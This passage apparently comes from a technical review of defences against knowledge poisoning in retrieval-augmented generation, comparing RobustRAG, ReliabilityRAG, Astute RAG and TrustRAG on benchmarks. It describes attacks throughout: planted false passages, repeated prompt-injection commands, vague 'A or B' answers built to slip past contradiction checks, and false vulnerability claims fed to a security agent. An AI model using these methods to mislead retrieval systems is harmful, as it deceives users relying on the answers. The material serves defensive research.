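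Ordinary RAG had a clean accuracy of 69% with Mistral and 61% with Llama on the free-text RealtimeQA questions. It had no certified accuracy, since one passage can always change its answer. With the defence, certified accuracy was much higher on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA than on the free-text one. Having options makes the questions easier, but some of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of counting free-text answers.

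An attacker may still fail on a question without a certificate. When the researchers planted one page that repeated a false claim ten times, Mistral with keyword aggregation still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, about the same as without an attack, and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. Ordinary RAG answered 16% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80%.

Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages grows. On the multiple-choice questions, it was still above 50% with three planted passages in ten. With five in ten it falls to zero, and no choice of thresholds could prevent this under a majority vote, because five honest passages can give the correct answer a lead of at most five votes and certification requires a lead of more than five.

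Attackers who can edit existing pages are harder to guard against. Mistral's certified accuracy was lower when the attacker could edit one passage instead of adding one, falling from 71% to 59% on multiple-choice questions and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with decoding.

Isolation also lowered scores when there was no attack. With GPT-3.5, keyword aggregation scored 56.4% on RealtimeQA, nine points below ordinary RAG. The loss was larger for short biographies, which another model graded out of 100. Mistral scored 78.4 with ordinary RAG, 71.2 with the better decoding version and 64.8 with keyword aggregation, since a list of keywords keeps little of a person's life story.

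In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) retested keyword aggregation, adapted to Llama 3 8B with five passages per question, and got mixed results. They compared answers with and without the defence on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the defence cut the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 64 to 42. On HotpotQA, it removed the claim from 15 answers but introduced it into 15 others, so the total stayed at 60. These counts include answers that mention the claim only to reject it. The small number of passages may also have mattered. If Dahal and Xiong kept the default thresholds, a keyword needed only one mention among the five answers to be kept, so the filter would have removed nothing.

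Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, criticise RobustRAG for its many model calls. Their own defence offers a different kind of provable guarantee and combines passages before the model answers. It forms every subset of a given size, converts each into a vector, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. It then gives the model the subset at the centre. This works only if most subsets contain no planted passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are free of planted passages if two are planted, but only 21, less than half, if three are.

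In one test on MS MARCO with a fifth of the passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate. They prove a limit on how far planted text can move the combined vector, but they don't prove that the answer stays correct. The vector for a passage naming Fuji can be very close to the vector for one naming Everest.

### Keeping the largest set without contradictions

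ReliabilityRAG also begins with isolated answers, but uses them to choose passages. Shen and colleagues argue that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities loses too much information. Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers from each passage separately. The system removes passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model, trained to judge how two statements relate, compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the pair counts as contradictory.
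3. The program draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set.
5. The language model reads the passages in that set together and writes the final answer.

In the ten-passage example, the six Everest passages form the largest set. Finding the largest set means checking every possible subset. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

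When two sets are the same size, the program chooses the one whose list of ranks comes first in order. If passages 1 and 4 support Everest and passages 2 and 3 support Fuji, Everest wins because 1 comes before 2. The rule suits web search, where the top rank is the hardest for an attacker to get, but an attacker who gets it will win ties.

Answers in the set can differ in wording and even in what they claim, as long as they do not conflict. This helps with long answers, but an attacker can exploit it with vague ones. Shen and colleagues tried planting instructions to answer "A or B", with A the correct answer and B the false one, because the contradiction test rarely flags such a statement. When the planted passage was ranked first, it entered the chosen set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for a plain false answer. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually answered A, which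 the genuine passages supported.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

With a perfect contradiction test, the chosen set is exactly the honest passages whenever k′ < k/2, because the honest passages agree with one another and outnumber the planted ones, and no planted passage can join them. This assumes that every honest passage is relevant and correct, or at least that none contradicts another. The old geography book that names Chimborazo would violate this assumption even without an attacker.

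Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect test. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest passages, not the number of groups as before. Let ε₁ be the highest chance that the test wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the highest chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. The theorem requires

k′ ≤ k/5, ε₁ < μ/m, and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m),

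where μ is a constant between 0 and ½ (unrelated to the keyword cut-off), δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The errors must also be independent from pair to pair. The chance that a planted passage enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The theorem holds only for sufficiently large k, but example values show how strict its conditions are. With eight honest passages and μ = ¼, they allow the test to miss up to about 23% of real contradictions but to wrongly report a contradiction only about 3% of the time. With 80 honest passages, the second limit falls to 0.3%. The model that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of sentence pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures do not translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, but they leave it unclear whether real systems meet the conditions. It is also doubtful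 that the errors are independent, because a phrase that causes an error against one honest answer will often do so against the others.

For small numbers of passages, the researchers simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Planted passages almost never got into the largest set until they made up more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty. The simulation also drew its errors independently.

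The guarantee is probabilistic and covers the passages the model will read, whereas RobustRAG's certificate gives certainty about the model's answer.

### Sampling when there are many passages

Checking every subset becomes impossible with hundreds of passages, so the variant for long lists draws 20 samples of two passages each. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn. The weight of each passage is 0.9 times that of the one above it, so with 50 passages the first has about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. The model answers from each sample, and the program looks for the largest set of samples whose answers do not conflict.

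If planted passages hold a share η of the weight (η here is not the decoding threshold), a sample of two passages is clean, meaning it contains no planted passage, with probability (1 − η)², or 81% for η = 0.1. Shen and colleagues calculate that at this value of η, at least half of the 20 samples will be clean with a probability of at least 97.86%. The chance of a safe selection is lower than that unless the contradiction test works perfectly on the samples.

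Irrelevant passages weaken the calculation further. Only 26% of the retrieved RealtimeQA passages contained the correct answer word for word. Once the system discards the samples that yield no answer, a planted passage makes up a larger share of what remains. This probably explains the 61.4% figure above, which comes from a test of this variant with Mistral 7B. A planted passage at rank 1 has only about a tenth of the weight but usually entered the chosen set. It did so for 12.3% of questions at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50.

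### Results against a single planted passage

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 500 Natural Questions, with ten passages each. They replaced one passage with an instruction to give a particular false answer, repeated ten times. This is prompt injection, in which planted text gives the model a command instead of a false fact. The table shows accuracy with no attack and with the planted passage at the top or bottom of the list:

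| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, clean | Rank 1 | Rank 10 | GPT-4o-mini, clean | Rank 1 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Astute RAG | 62.2% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The two methods that use isolation lost little accuracy with either model. Astute RAG stayed accurate with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained to resist planted instructions, but its accuracy fell sharply with the small Llama model. When one call reads all the sources, safety depends heavily on how well the model ignores commands in them. When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG also avoided most of RobustRAG's loss of accuracy, probably because the model reads full passages at the end. In that setting, GPT-4o-mini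 scored 80.1 on biographies with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

The differences were smaller when the planted passage contained false statements instead of a command. With GPT-4o-mini and the passage at rank 1, accuracy was 64.2% for ReliabilityRAG, 58.6% for ordinary RAG, 58.0% for RobustRAG and 57.0% for Astute RAG.

Some of ReliabilityRAG's protection seems to come from giving the model fewer passages and favouring those ranked near the top. In a further test, the researchers reversed the result of each contradiction check with a probability of 50%, which makes the checks no better than coin tosses. On RealtimeQA with Mistral 7B, accuracy under attack was still 51–55%, compared with 60–70% when the checks worked normally and as low as 12% for ordinary RAG.

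### When the answer is spread over several passages

Isolation works badly when no single passage is enough to answer the question. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA. The question asks for the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage, about the film, identifies the actress as Shirley Temple. Another describes Temple's career but does not connect her to the question. A model that reads either passage alone should reply "I don't know".

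The two genuine passages then contribute no votes, so a planted passage that states a complete false answer can win unopposed. This may partly explain why keyword aggregation did not reduce the total on HotpotQA in Dahal and Xiong's retest. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read several passages together at the end, but only after removing those that gave no answer by themselves. Larger groups help only if the passages that belong together are neighbours in the ranking, and even neighbours can be separated. With groups of two, for example, the second and third passages fall into different groups.

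Kumar measured how well a model recognises useful evidence when it judges one passage at a time. The score is the chance that the model ranks a needed passage above an unneeded one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.927 on SQuAD, where one passage is enough, but between 0.523 and 0.643 on three sets of questions that require several passages. In a related test on HotpotQA, Kumar gave the model the correct answer to check. Single passages scored 0.664, and the two needed passages together scored 0.881. Kumar tested filters rather than RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, but both of those methods also depend on judging passages separately.

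One possible remedy, which Xiang and colleagues suggest for RobustRAG, is to split the question. The system first asks who played Corliss Archer, then which position Shirley Temple held, and runs the defence on each part. In Kumar's tests, replacing the full question with the right sub-question raised the score for later steps from 0.546 to 0.840, but those sub-questions came with the dataset. When a 7B model wrote them, the score was only 0.637 if the model was given the top passage, and no better than guessing if it wasn't. Splitting also gives an attacker more targets, since a false answer to the first part makes the system search for the wrong person in the second.

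Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) propose a compromise in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. They put all the passages into one prompt but block the connections through which the model would interpret one passage in the light of another. A planted page can therefore no longer affect how the model interprets the genuine pages, but the model can still draw on all the passages when it answers, for example by combining the film passage with the one about Temple.

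With Llama 8B and one planted passage in five, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 15% to 23% and cut the attack success rate from 68% to 41%. With two planted passages, accuracy rose from 11% to 13%, and the attack still succeeded on 63% of questions. The change lowered accuracy when there was no attack, though brief extra training made up the loss. It also requires access to the model's internals, and it offers no certificate because nothing limits how much a single passage can influence the answer.

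## What the model's own knowledge adds, and when it misleads

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both depend mainly on the retrieved passages. If planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that answer the question, counting them more carefully will not help. The model's internal knowledge is another source, which an attacker can change only by tampering with the model or its training data. An attacker may fill the search results with pages about Mount Fuji, but a model that reads only the question will still recall Everest.

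The value of the model's own knowledge depends on how often it is correct and on whether the system can detect when it is.

### How often memory and retrieval correct each other

Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each of their roughly 1,000 questions twice, once from memory and once with ten retrieved passages. Roughly 70% of the Google results for these questions lacked the answer. On 19.2% of the questions, about 200, the two answers conflicted and one of them was right. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%.

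Any rule that always prefers one source will therefore get about half the conflicts wrong. The overall scores were also almost the same, at 54.5% from memory and 55.5% with ordinary RAG. These figures imply that both answers were right on about 45% of the questions, so a system that chose correctly in every conflict would score about 65%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts.

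The near-even split is an average over four quite different sets of questions:

| Questions | From memory | With ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| BioASQ | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| PopQA | 29.8% | 36.0% |

Retrieval lowered accuracy on general questions, many of which the model could already answer, and raised it on biomedical and obscure ones. A system that used the model's own knowledge for the two general sets and retrieval for the other two would have scored about 58%. That is better than always using one or the other, but it achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over ordinary RAG. The rest would require choosing between the two for each question.

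The 47.4% figure is also not one to build into a system, because it depends on the model and the documents. The model's memory would be right in fewer conflicts if the model were weaker or the documents were carefully checked, and in more if someone had deliberately planted false information in the documents.

### Facts that memory lacks or has wrong

The model's memory is least useful for facts that few people write about, as the PopQA score shows. It is no use for private facts, because a model that has never seen a company's leave policy, for example, can only guess from what other companies do.

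The same problem arises with recent events, and an attacker can exploit it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave an AI security agent false claims about software vulnerabilities. The agent rejected all three claims about well-documented cases but adopted seven of the eight about vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training.

Facts that change are harder still, because the model may remember an answer that used to be correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least able to move a model away from its own answer when the fact was changing or disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Models may therefore keep the answer they remember in some of the cases where they most need a newer source.

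Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a different pattern in 450 PopQA questions, which mostly concern settled facts such as who directed a film. Popularity predicted resistance, but the number of times editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, did not. Jeripity Venkata suggests that revisions to settled facts are mostly routine maintenance, which would make the two findings compatible.

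A model can also recall something false without showing any doubt, as when Claude named Zachary Levi as the actor who plays Dave Seville. Such errors may have been fairly common, since Claude wrote a passage from memory for about 69% of the questions but answered only 54.5% correctly without retrieval. Unless Claude recalled much more when writing passages than when answering directly, at least one in five of those passages supported a wrong answer.

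### How easily a document overrides memory

A model that knows the right answer may still not give it. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

In another version, the model first answered from memory and then read the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Answering first resembles the recall step in Astute RAG, and these results suggest that recall alone helps only a little. Models gave way less often on well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 84.6% of the least-known facts and 53.8% of the best-known.

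Some of those models may not have known the answer in the first place. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, therefore used only questions that all five of their models had repeatedly answered correctly without help. They then added a document supporting a wrong answer. The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose false claims are more obvious. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

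Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, and those were much more likely to give the correct answer. With Gemini and the two open-weight models, the reasoning often mentioned the conflict but the answer to the user did not. The link between pointing out the conflict and answering correctly is only a correlation, but it supports Astute RAG's approach of making the model set out the competing accounts before it chooses.

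Models often follow documents without checking whether they are right. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions. Models switched to the document's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong, but kept their own answer only about 31% of the time when it was right and the document's was wrong. Training on a mix of reliable and unreliable sources made the models better at telling them apart.

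The prompt also affects how much a model uses its own knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, asking the models to use their own knowledge cut the share of false answers they took from the document to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Telling a model to answer only from the passages can stop it from using its own knowledge at all. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with this instruction and three true but irrelevant passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages. A developer who adds a recall step to an existing system should therefore check whether the prompt already contains such an instruction, which would work against the new step.

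### Preference for model-written text

Astute RAG avoids some of this by having the model write out what it remembers as a passage, which appears alongside the documents. But that passage may then get too much weight.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models one retrieved passage and one model-written passage, in random order and at similar lengths. They kept only questions for which one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the model-written passage was the right one, but only 17.7% when the retrieved passage was. It had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. On TriviaQA the scores were 94.6% and 19.1%.

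Across both groups of Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered about 61% correctly. Always trusting the model-written passage would have given 59%, so seeing both passages improved its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

An obvious explanation is that a model prefers text that matches its memory. To test this, Tan, Sun and colleagues looked at questions where the model's unaided answer differed from both passages. In one such group, GPT-3.5 still took 67.8% of its answers from the passage it had written and 12.9% from the retrieved one. They found two causes that seemed to matter more:

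- **Similarity to the question.** Model-written passages tend to repeat the question's wording and state an answer directly. On one set of questions, their word overlap with the question was 0.37, against 0.18 for retrieved passages. The bias was stronger where this gap was wider.
- **Completeness.** Retrieval systems usually cut documents into pieces of fixed length, which can separate a statement from its explanation. A model-written passage is complete. When the researchers had the model write longer passages and cut them to the same length as the retrieved ones, the bias shrank.

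They measured the bias as

(g − r) / (g + r),

where g is the share of answers that match the model-written passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the model-written passage, and 0 means no preference. Cutting the passages lowered GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions from 0.75 to 0.48, and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22.

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports little bias of this kind. When answering questions, models showed minimal preference for their own passages and tended to choose factual ones, especially where they had prior knowledge of the subject. The study tested whether a model favours its own text over other authors' text, whereas Tan, Sun and colleagues mainly compared model-written text with fragments of Wikipedia. Both results could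 be right if models favour a style of writing that many models share.

More recent evidence points that way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined results from an earlier study in which models favoured text written by models, and detected no extra preference for a model's own text. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured their own passages somewhat more, but those models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

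The two causes may also explain why newer models readily followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, even after answering from memory, since each sentence was complete and closely matched the wording of the question. If so, the bias does not reliably protect the model's memory, because an attacker can write passages with the same qualities or have a language model write them.

A developer can reduce the imbalance by retrieving whole paragraphs instead of fixed-length pieces, and by asking for a recalled passage no longer than the retrieved ones.

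### When adding memory lowers accuracy

TrustRAG shows both sides of the trade-off, because researchers have tested it with its clustering filter alone and with the second stage, which compares the remaining passages with the model's memory. These are the results on Natural Questions from Zhou and colleagues, who designed TrustRAG, and from Li and colleagues, who retested it in the CoordGuard study:

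| Test | Clean accuracy, filter only | With memory stage | Attack success, filter only | With memory stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 81% | 6% | 2% |
| Zhou, Mistral Nemo 12B | 66% | 66% | 3% | 1% |
| Zhou, GPT-4o | 76% | 81% | 6% | 1% |
| Li, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the second stage cut attack success and either raised clean accuracy or left it unchanged. It helped most against a single planted passage, which has no close neighbours for the filter to find. With Llama and one planted instruction, adding the stage cut attack success from 52% to 2%. But on HotpotQA, adding it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy under the main poisoning attack from 82% to 77%.

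Li and colleagues found that the stage lowered accuracy by more than eight points when there was no attack, and from 18.7% to 16.7% under attack. Its only benefit was that the system gave the attacker's chosen answer less often, with attack success falling by about four points. That could be worthwhile where the attacker's answer would do more harm than an ordinary mistake, but not in a general question-answering service.

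The most likely reason for the difference is the models' own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15.5% of Li and colleagues' questions correctly from memory, so most of what it recalled would have been useless or wrong. Zhou and colleagues' questions seem to have been much easier, since undefended RAG with a model of similar size scored more than twice as high on them. But a small model may also be bad at sorting and comparing passages, which this stage requires, and the retest does not separate the two effects.

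### Detecting which questions a model can answer

A system could avoid much of this problem if it used the model's memory only when that memory was correct. Li and colleagues tried this with the same Qwen model, using a router to send each question either to the model alone or through their filter, CoordGuard. They compared this router with an oracle router that had information no real system has about which questions the model would answer correctly from memory.

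| How the router chose | Questions answered from memory | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only, no router | 0% | 21.6% |
| Probability of the model's answer | 2.5% | 21.8% |
| Agreement among five answers | 12% | 21.9% |
| Oracle | 15.6% | 28.2% |

The oracle gained 6.6 points, and the two usable signals gained 0.2 and 0.3.

The first signal was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer, a common measure of confidence on which values nearer zero mean more confidence. It averaged −4.79 on questions the model could answer and −3.67 on those it could not, so the model was typically more confident when it was wrong.

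For the second, the model answered each question five times, and the system measured how often the most common answer came up. This worked better: the most common answer made up 89% of the responses on average for questions the model knew, and 67% for the others. It still failed as a router, probably because the model knew so few of the answers. If a model knows 15.6% of the answers, a signal that selects 80% of the questions it knows and 20% of those it doesn't will select about 12 known questions and 17 unknown ones in every hundred, so most of the answers taken from memory will be wrong.

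A model that knew half the answers would do far better with the same signal, since it would know the answers to four in five of the selected questions. Li and colleagues tested no model with more than about nine billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. For small models, though, neither signal is good enough to decide when to trust the model's memory.

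### A rule by type of question

The type of question is an easier guide, and a developer often knows it in advance from what the system is for. The evidence above supports roughly these weights:

| Type of question | Example | Weight for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Settled and widely documented | The highest mountain | Count memory as one source, and treat a conflict with the passages as a warning |
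| Settled but obscure or specialised | The director of a little-known film | Use memory to support an answer that a passage also gives, but not to overrule the passages |
| Recent or likely to change | The current holder of an office | None; compare the dates of the passages |
| Private | A company's leave policy | None; leave out the recall step |

In the first case, the model can answer from memory when the search finds nothing relevant, as long as the system tells the user that no document supports the answer. If several passages contradict a well-known fact, the system should show the disagreement or pass the question to a person, because the passages may be poisoned or the fact may have changed since training. For the last two types, it is appropriate to instruct the model to answer only from the passages, although it then can't use its memory as a defence if those passages are poisoned.

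Before using the first row, a developer should compare the model's accuracy with and without retrieval on a sample of real user questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally accurate either way on Wang and colleagues' questions, so its memory was worth adding. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly less than half as often from memory as with clean retrieval, so a system built on it would probably do better without the recall step.

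## Results when retrieval is noisy but nobody coordinates it

Wang and colleagues designed Astute RAG for ordinary search results, where most bad passages appear by accident and seldom repeat the same error.

### The main test on web search results

Wang and colleagues sent 1,042 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ and PopQA to Google. For each question, they took the first ten websites they could open among the top 30 results and kept the paragraph from each that matched Google's snippet. They did not select questions or write answers to suit the search results, so a search might not find the answer. They scored by string match, counting a response as correct if its marked answer contained an accepted answer.

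The competing methods included RobustRAG, GenRead and InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages support its answer. They also included Self-Route, which switches between answering from memory and answering from the passages, and USC (universal self-consistency), which samples several responses and combines them. USC uses about three times as many tokens as the other methods.

These are the overall scores, all from 2024 models:

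| Model | Memory only | Ordinary RAG | Best rival | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.8% (InstructRAG) | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 57.6% (Self-Route) | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.5% (USC) | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.2% (Self-Route) | 51.3% |

Astute RAG came first on all four models, leading the best rival by about 30 questions on Claude, 17 on Gemini, four on Mistral-Large and one on Mistral-Nemo. If two equally good methods differed on 150 questions, with one right and the other wrong on each, chance would typically separate their totals by about 12 questions (the square root of 150). On that assumption, the lead on Claude is probably real, the lead on Gemini could be luck, and the other two are negligible. The close rival on Mistral-Large was USC, which used far more tokens. The best of the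 rivals that used fewer tokens scored 56.7% on that model.

Wang and colleagues report a relative improvement over the best rival of 6.85% for Claude and 4.13% for Gemini, but their table gives 4.9% and 2.8%. They also say the improvement is much higher on specialised questions, which the table does not support. On BioASQ, the biomedical set, Astute RAG did not come first with any of the four models, and with the three larger models it gained less over ordinary RAG there than on any other set. With Claude, for example, it gained 2.1 points on BioASQ and between 7.4 and 8.4 on the others.

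RobustRAG's performance depended heavily on the model. It scored 56.5% with Claude, a point above ordinary RAG, but only 45.6% with Gemini, which often refused to answer when given one passage at a time.

String matching adds some uncertainty to all these figures. *A²Search* (2025) roughly estimates that the official list is missing valid answers for 12.7% of questions in Natural Questions, 14.7% in PopQA and 7.0% in TriviaQA. A method that found one of those answers would get no credit. This probably affects all the methods to a similar degree, but these percentages are larger than any of Astute RAG's leads.

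### Why the gain nearly disappears on a small model

Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, answered much less accurately from memory than the larger models did. It scored 40.2% from memory and 48.3% with ordinary RAG. Astute RAG scored three points higher than ordinary RAG, compared with five or six points higher on the larger models. The gain was zero on PopQA and 0.3 points on BioASQ.

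Simply switching between memory and retrieval did almost as well overall, at 51.2%, so a developer using a model of this size has little reason to prefer the more elaborate method on accuracy alone. USC, the strongest competing method on Mistral-Large, fell to 39.6% on Mistral-Nemo, nearly nine points below ordinary RAG, possibly because small models are bad at combining several answers.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Astute RAG on two other small models, using Natural Questions with a single Google page per question. With Llama 3 8B, Astute RAG scored 51.2%, against 47.8% for InstructRAG and 46.5% for Self-Route. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 49.7%, against 50.3% for InstructRAG. There is very little to group in one page, so this mostly tests whether the model can weigh its memory against a single source. Astute RAG can help a small model do that, but not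 reliably.

### Where the improvement comes from

On Claude, Astute RAG answered about 65 more questions correctly than ordinary RAG, a gain of 6.2 points. Most of the gain comes from the 19.2% of questions on which memory and retrieval conflicted. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of these, against 52.6% for ordinary RAG, and the difference is worth

0.192 × (80 − 52.6) ≈ 5.3 points.

The same calculation applies to Self-Route, which scored 58.1% with Claude. If it always gave one of the two original answers, it must have chosen the correct one in about two-thirds of conflicts. Setting out the competing accounts seems to help a capable model choose between sources.

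The remaining gain is about ten questions. Wang and colleagues found that Astute RAG sometimes answered correctly when the model had failed both from memory and with retrieval, and they suggest that it combined partly correct information from the two. That is possible, but because both methods got these questions wrong, the score on them can only go up, and any new prompt would probably get a few right by luck.

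When questions were grouped by retrieval precision, the share of passages that contain the correct answer, Astute RAG did better than the other methods at every level. Its lead at high precision is reassuring, because using the model's memory could easily have introduced errors into questions that the passages already answered well. When precision was near zero, every other method that used retrieval did worse than the model alone.

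On average, only about three passages in ten contained the correct answer. Agreement can still identify the correct answer when most of the other seven are irrelevant, because the three correct passages may then be the largest group giving the same answer. They would be outnumbered if the other seven all gave the same wrong answer.

### When every passage is unhelpful

Wang and colleagues tested a worst case using RGB, an existing benchmark that supplies both useful and unhelpful passages. They gave Claude five passages per question, all unhelpful. With ordinary RAG, Claude scored more than 50 points lower than it did with no passages. The rival methods did better than ordinary RAG but still scored well below Claude alone. Astute RAG came close to Claude's score without passages, which is about as well as any method could do, since the passages contained nothing useful.

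Claude must have known the answers to more than half of the questions, or its score could not have fallen by 50 points. The test therefore shows that Astute RAG can preserve what a model already knows. It provides little evidence about questions the model can't answer from its own knowledge, where the best response to five useless passages is to admit that the answer is missing.

Much newer models can still score lower with retrieval than without it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that research groups can run on their own computers. In its tests, supplying five retrieved abstracts lowered the score by 0.211 for Qwen3.6, 0.176 for Qwen3.8 and 0.306 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with the same model without retrieval. When the search missed the relevant document, the Qwen models tended to treat the information as unavailable and decline to answer. Without the abstracts, they tried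 to answer from memory and were sometimes right. The drop for gpt-oss-20b had a different cause. Astute RAG's recall step directly addresses the Qwen models' problem by adding a passage from the model's memory to the pool. *MuninAI* instead proposes searching again and verifying the results.

### Why a faithful summary can still be wrong

Wang and colleagues had a language model check the steps between the passages and the final answer. It judged the consolidation correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores correct in 95.0%. These figures look hard to reconcile with Claude's final accuracy of 61.7%. If they cover the same questions, then in more than a third of responses the model checking the steps accepted the consolidation but the final answer was wrong.

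The explanation is in the judge's instructions, which are to rate the consolidation only against the input passages and the confidence scores only against the consolidated text. The instructions also include a warning that a response can pass both checks and still give the wrong answer.

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a minor novelist who was born in 1872. Three of the ten retrieved passages come from websites that copied the year 1871 from the same faulty reference book, the other seven are irrelevant, and the model has no stored information about the novelist. A correct consolidation puts the three websites in one group and drops the rest. The model then gives 1871 a high confidence score because three sources agree, so the answer is wrong even though both steps were done correctly.

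The 98.2% figure is still useful to a developer because it suggests that a capable model rarely garbles the passages while sorting them. If so, most of the remaining errors must come from what the passages and the model's memory contain, or from the choice between groups. However, the 95.0% figure does not mean that an answer with a confidence score of 95% is right 95% of the time. To find out how often such answers are right, a developer would have to compare the scores with known answers.

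### Questions with several correct answers

The main test accepts any one answer from the official list. Real questions can be ambiguous, and then two passages may disagree without either being wrong. To test this alongside other problems, Wang, Prasad and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions about names that more than one person or thing can share. Each question comes with a random mixture of documents:

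| Per question | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1–3 | 2.20 |
| Documents supporting each correct answer | 1–3 | 1.77 |
| Documents supporting a false answer | 0–2 | 0.61 |
| Irrelevant or low-quality documents | 0–2 | 1.08 |

The supporting documents are extracts of up to 100 words from web pages. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in another retrieved document with a plausible wrong one. Questions have an average of 5.53 documents, and about 70% of these support a correct answer, compared with 30% in the Google test. RAMDocs is hard because its scoring, like that of AmbigDocs, requires every correct answer and no false one.

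The researchers compared Astute RAG with their own debate method, MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model. They allowed up to three rounds and stopped early if no copy changed its answer. They also used part of FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is correct. The results are from 2025:

| Questions | Model | Memory only | One prompt with all documents | Astute RAG | Debate |
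|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval | Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 44.6% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval | GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 38.5% |
| RAMDocs | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs | Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs | GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

On FaithEval, Astute RAG beat the single prompt by between 6 and 13 points. On RAMDocs, it made almost no difference with the two larger models and lowered the score by 12 points with GPT-4o-mini. Its benefit therefore depended on there being one right answer. The debate method scored highest in every row, but its best RAMDocs score was only 34.4%.

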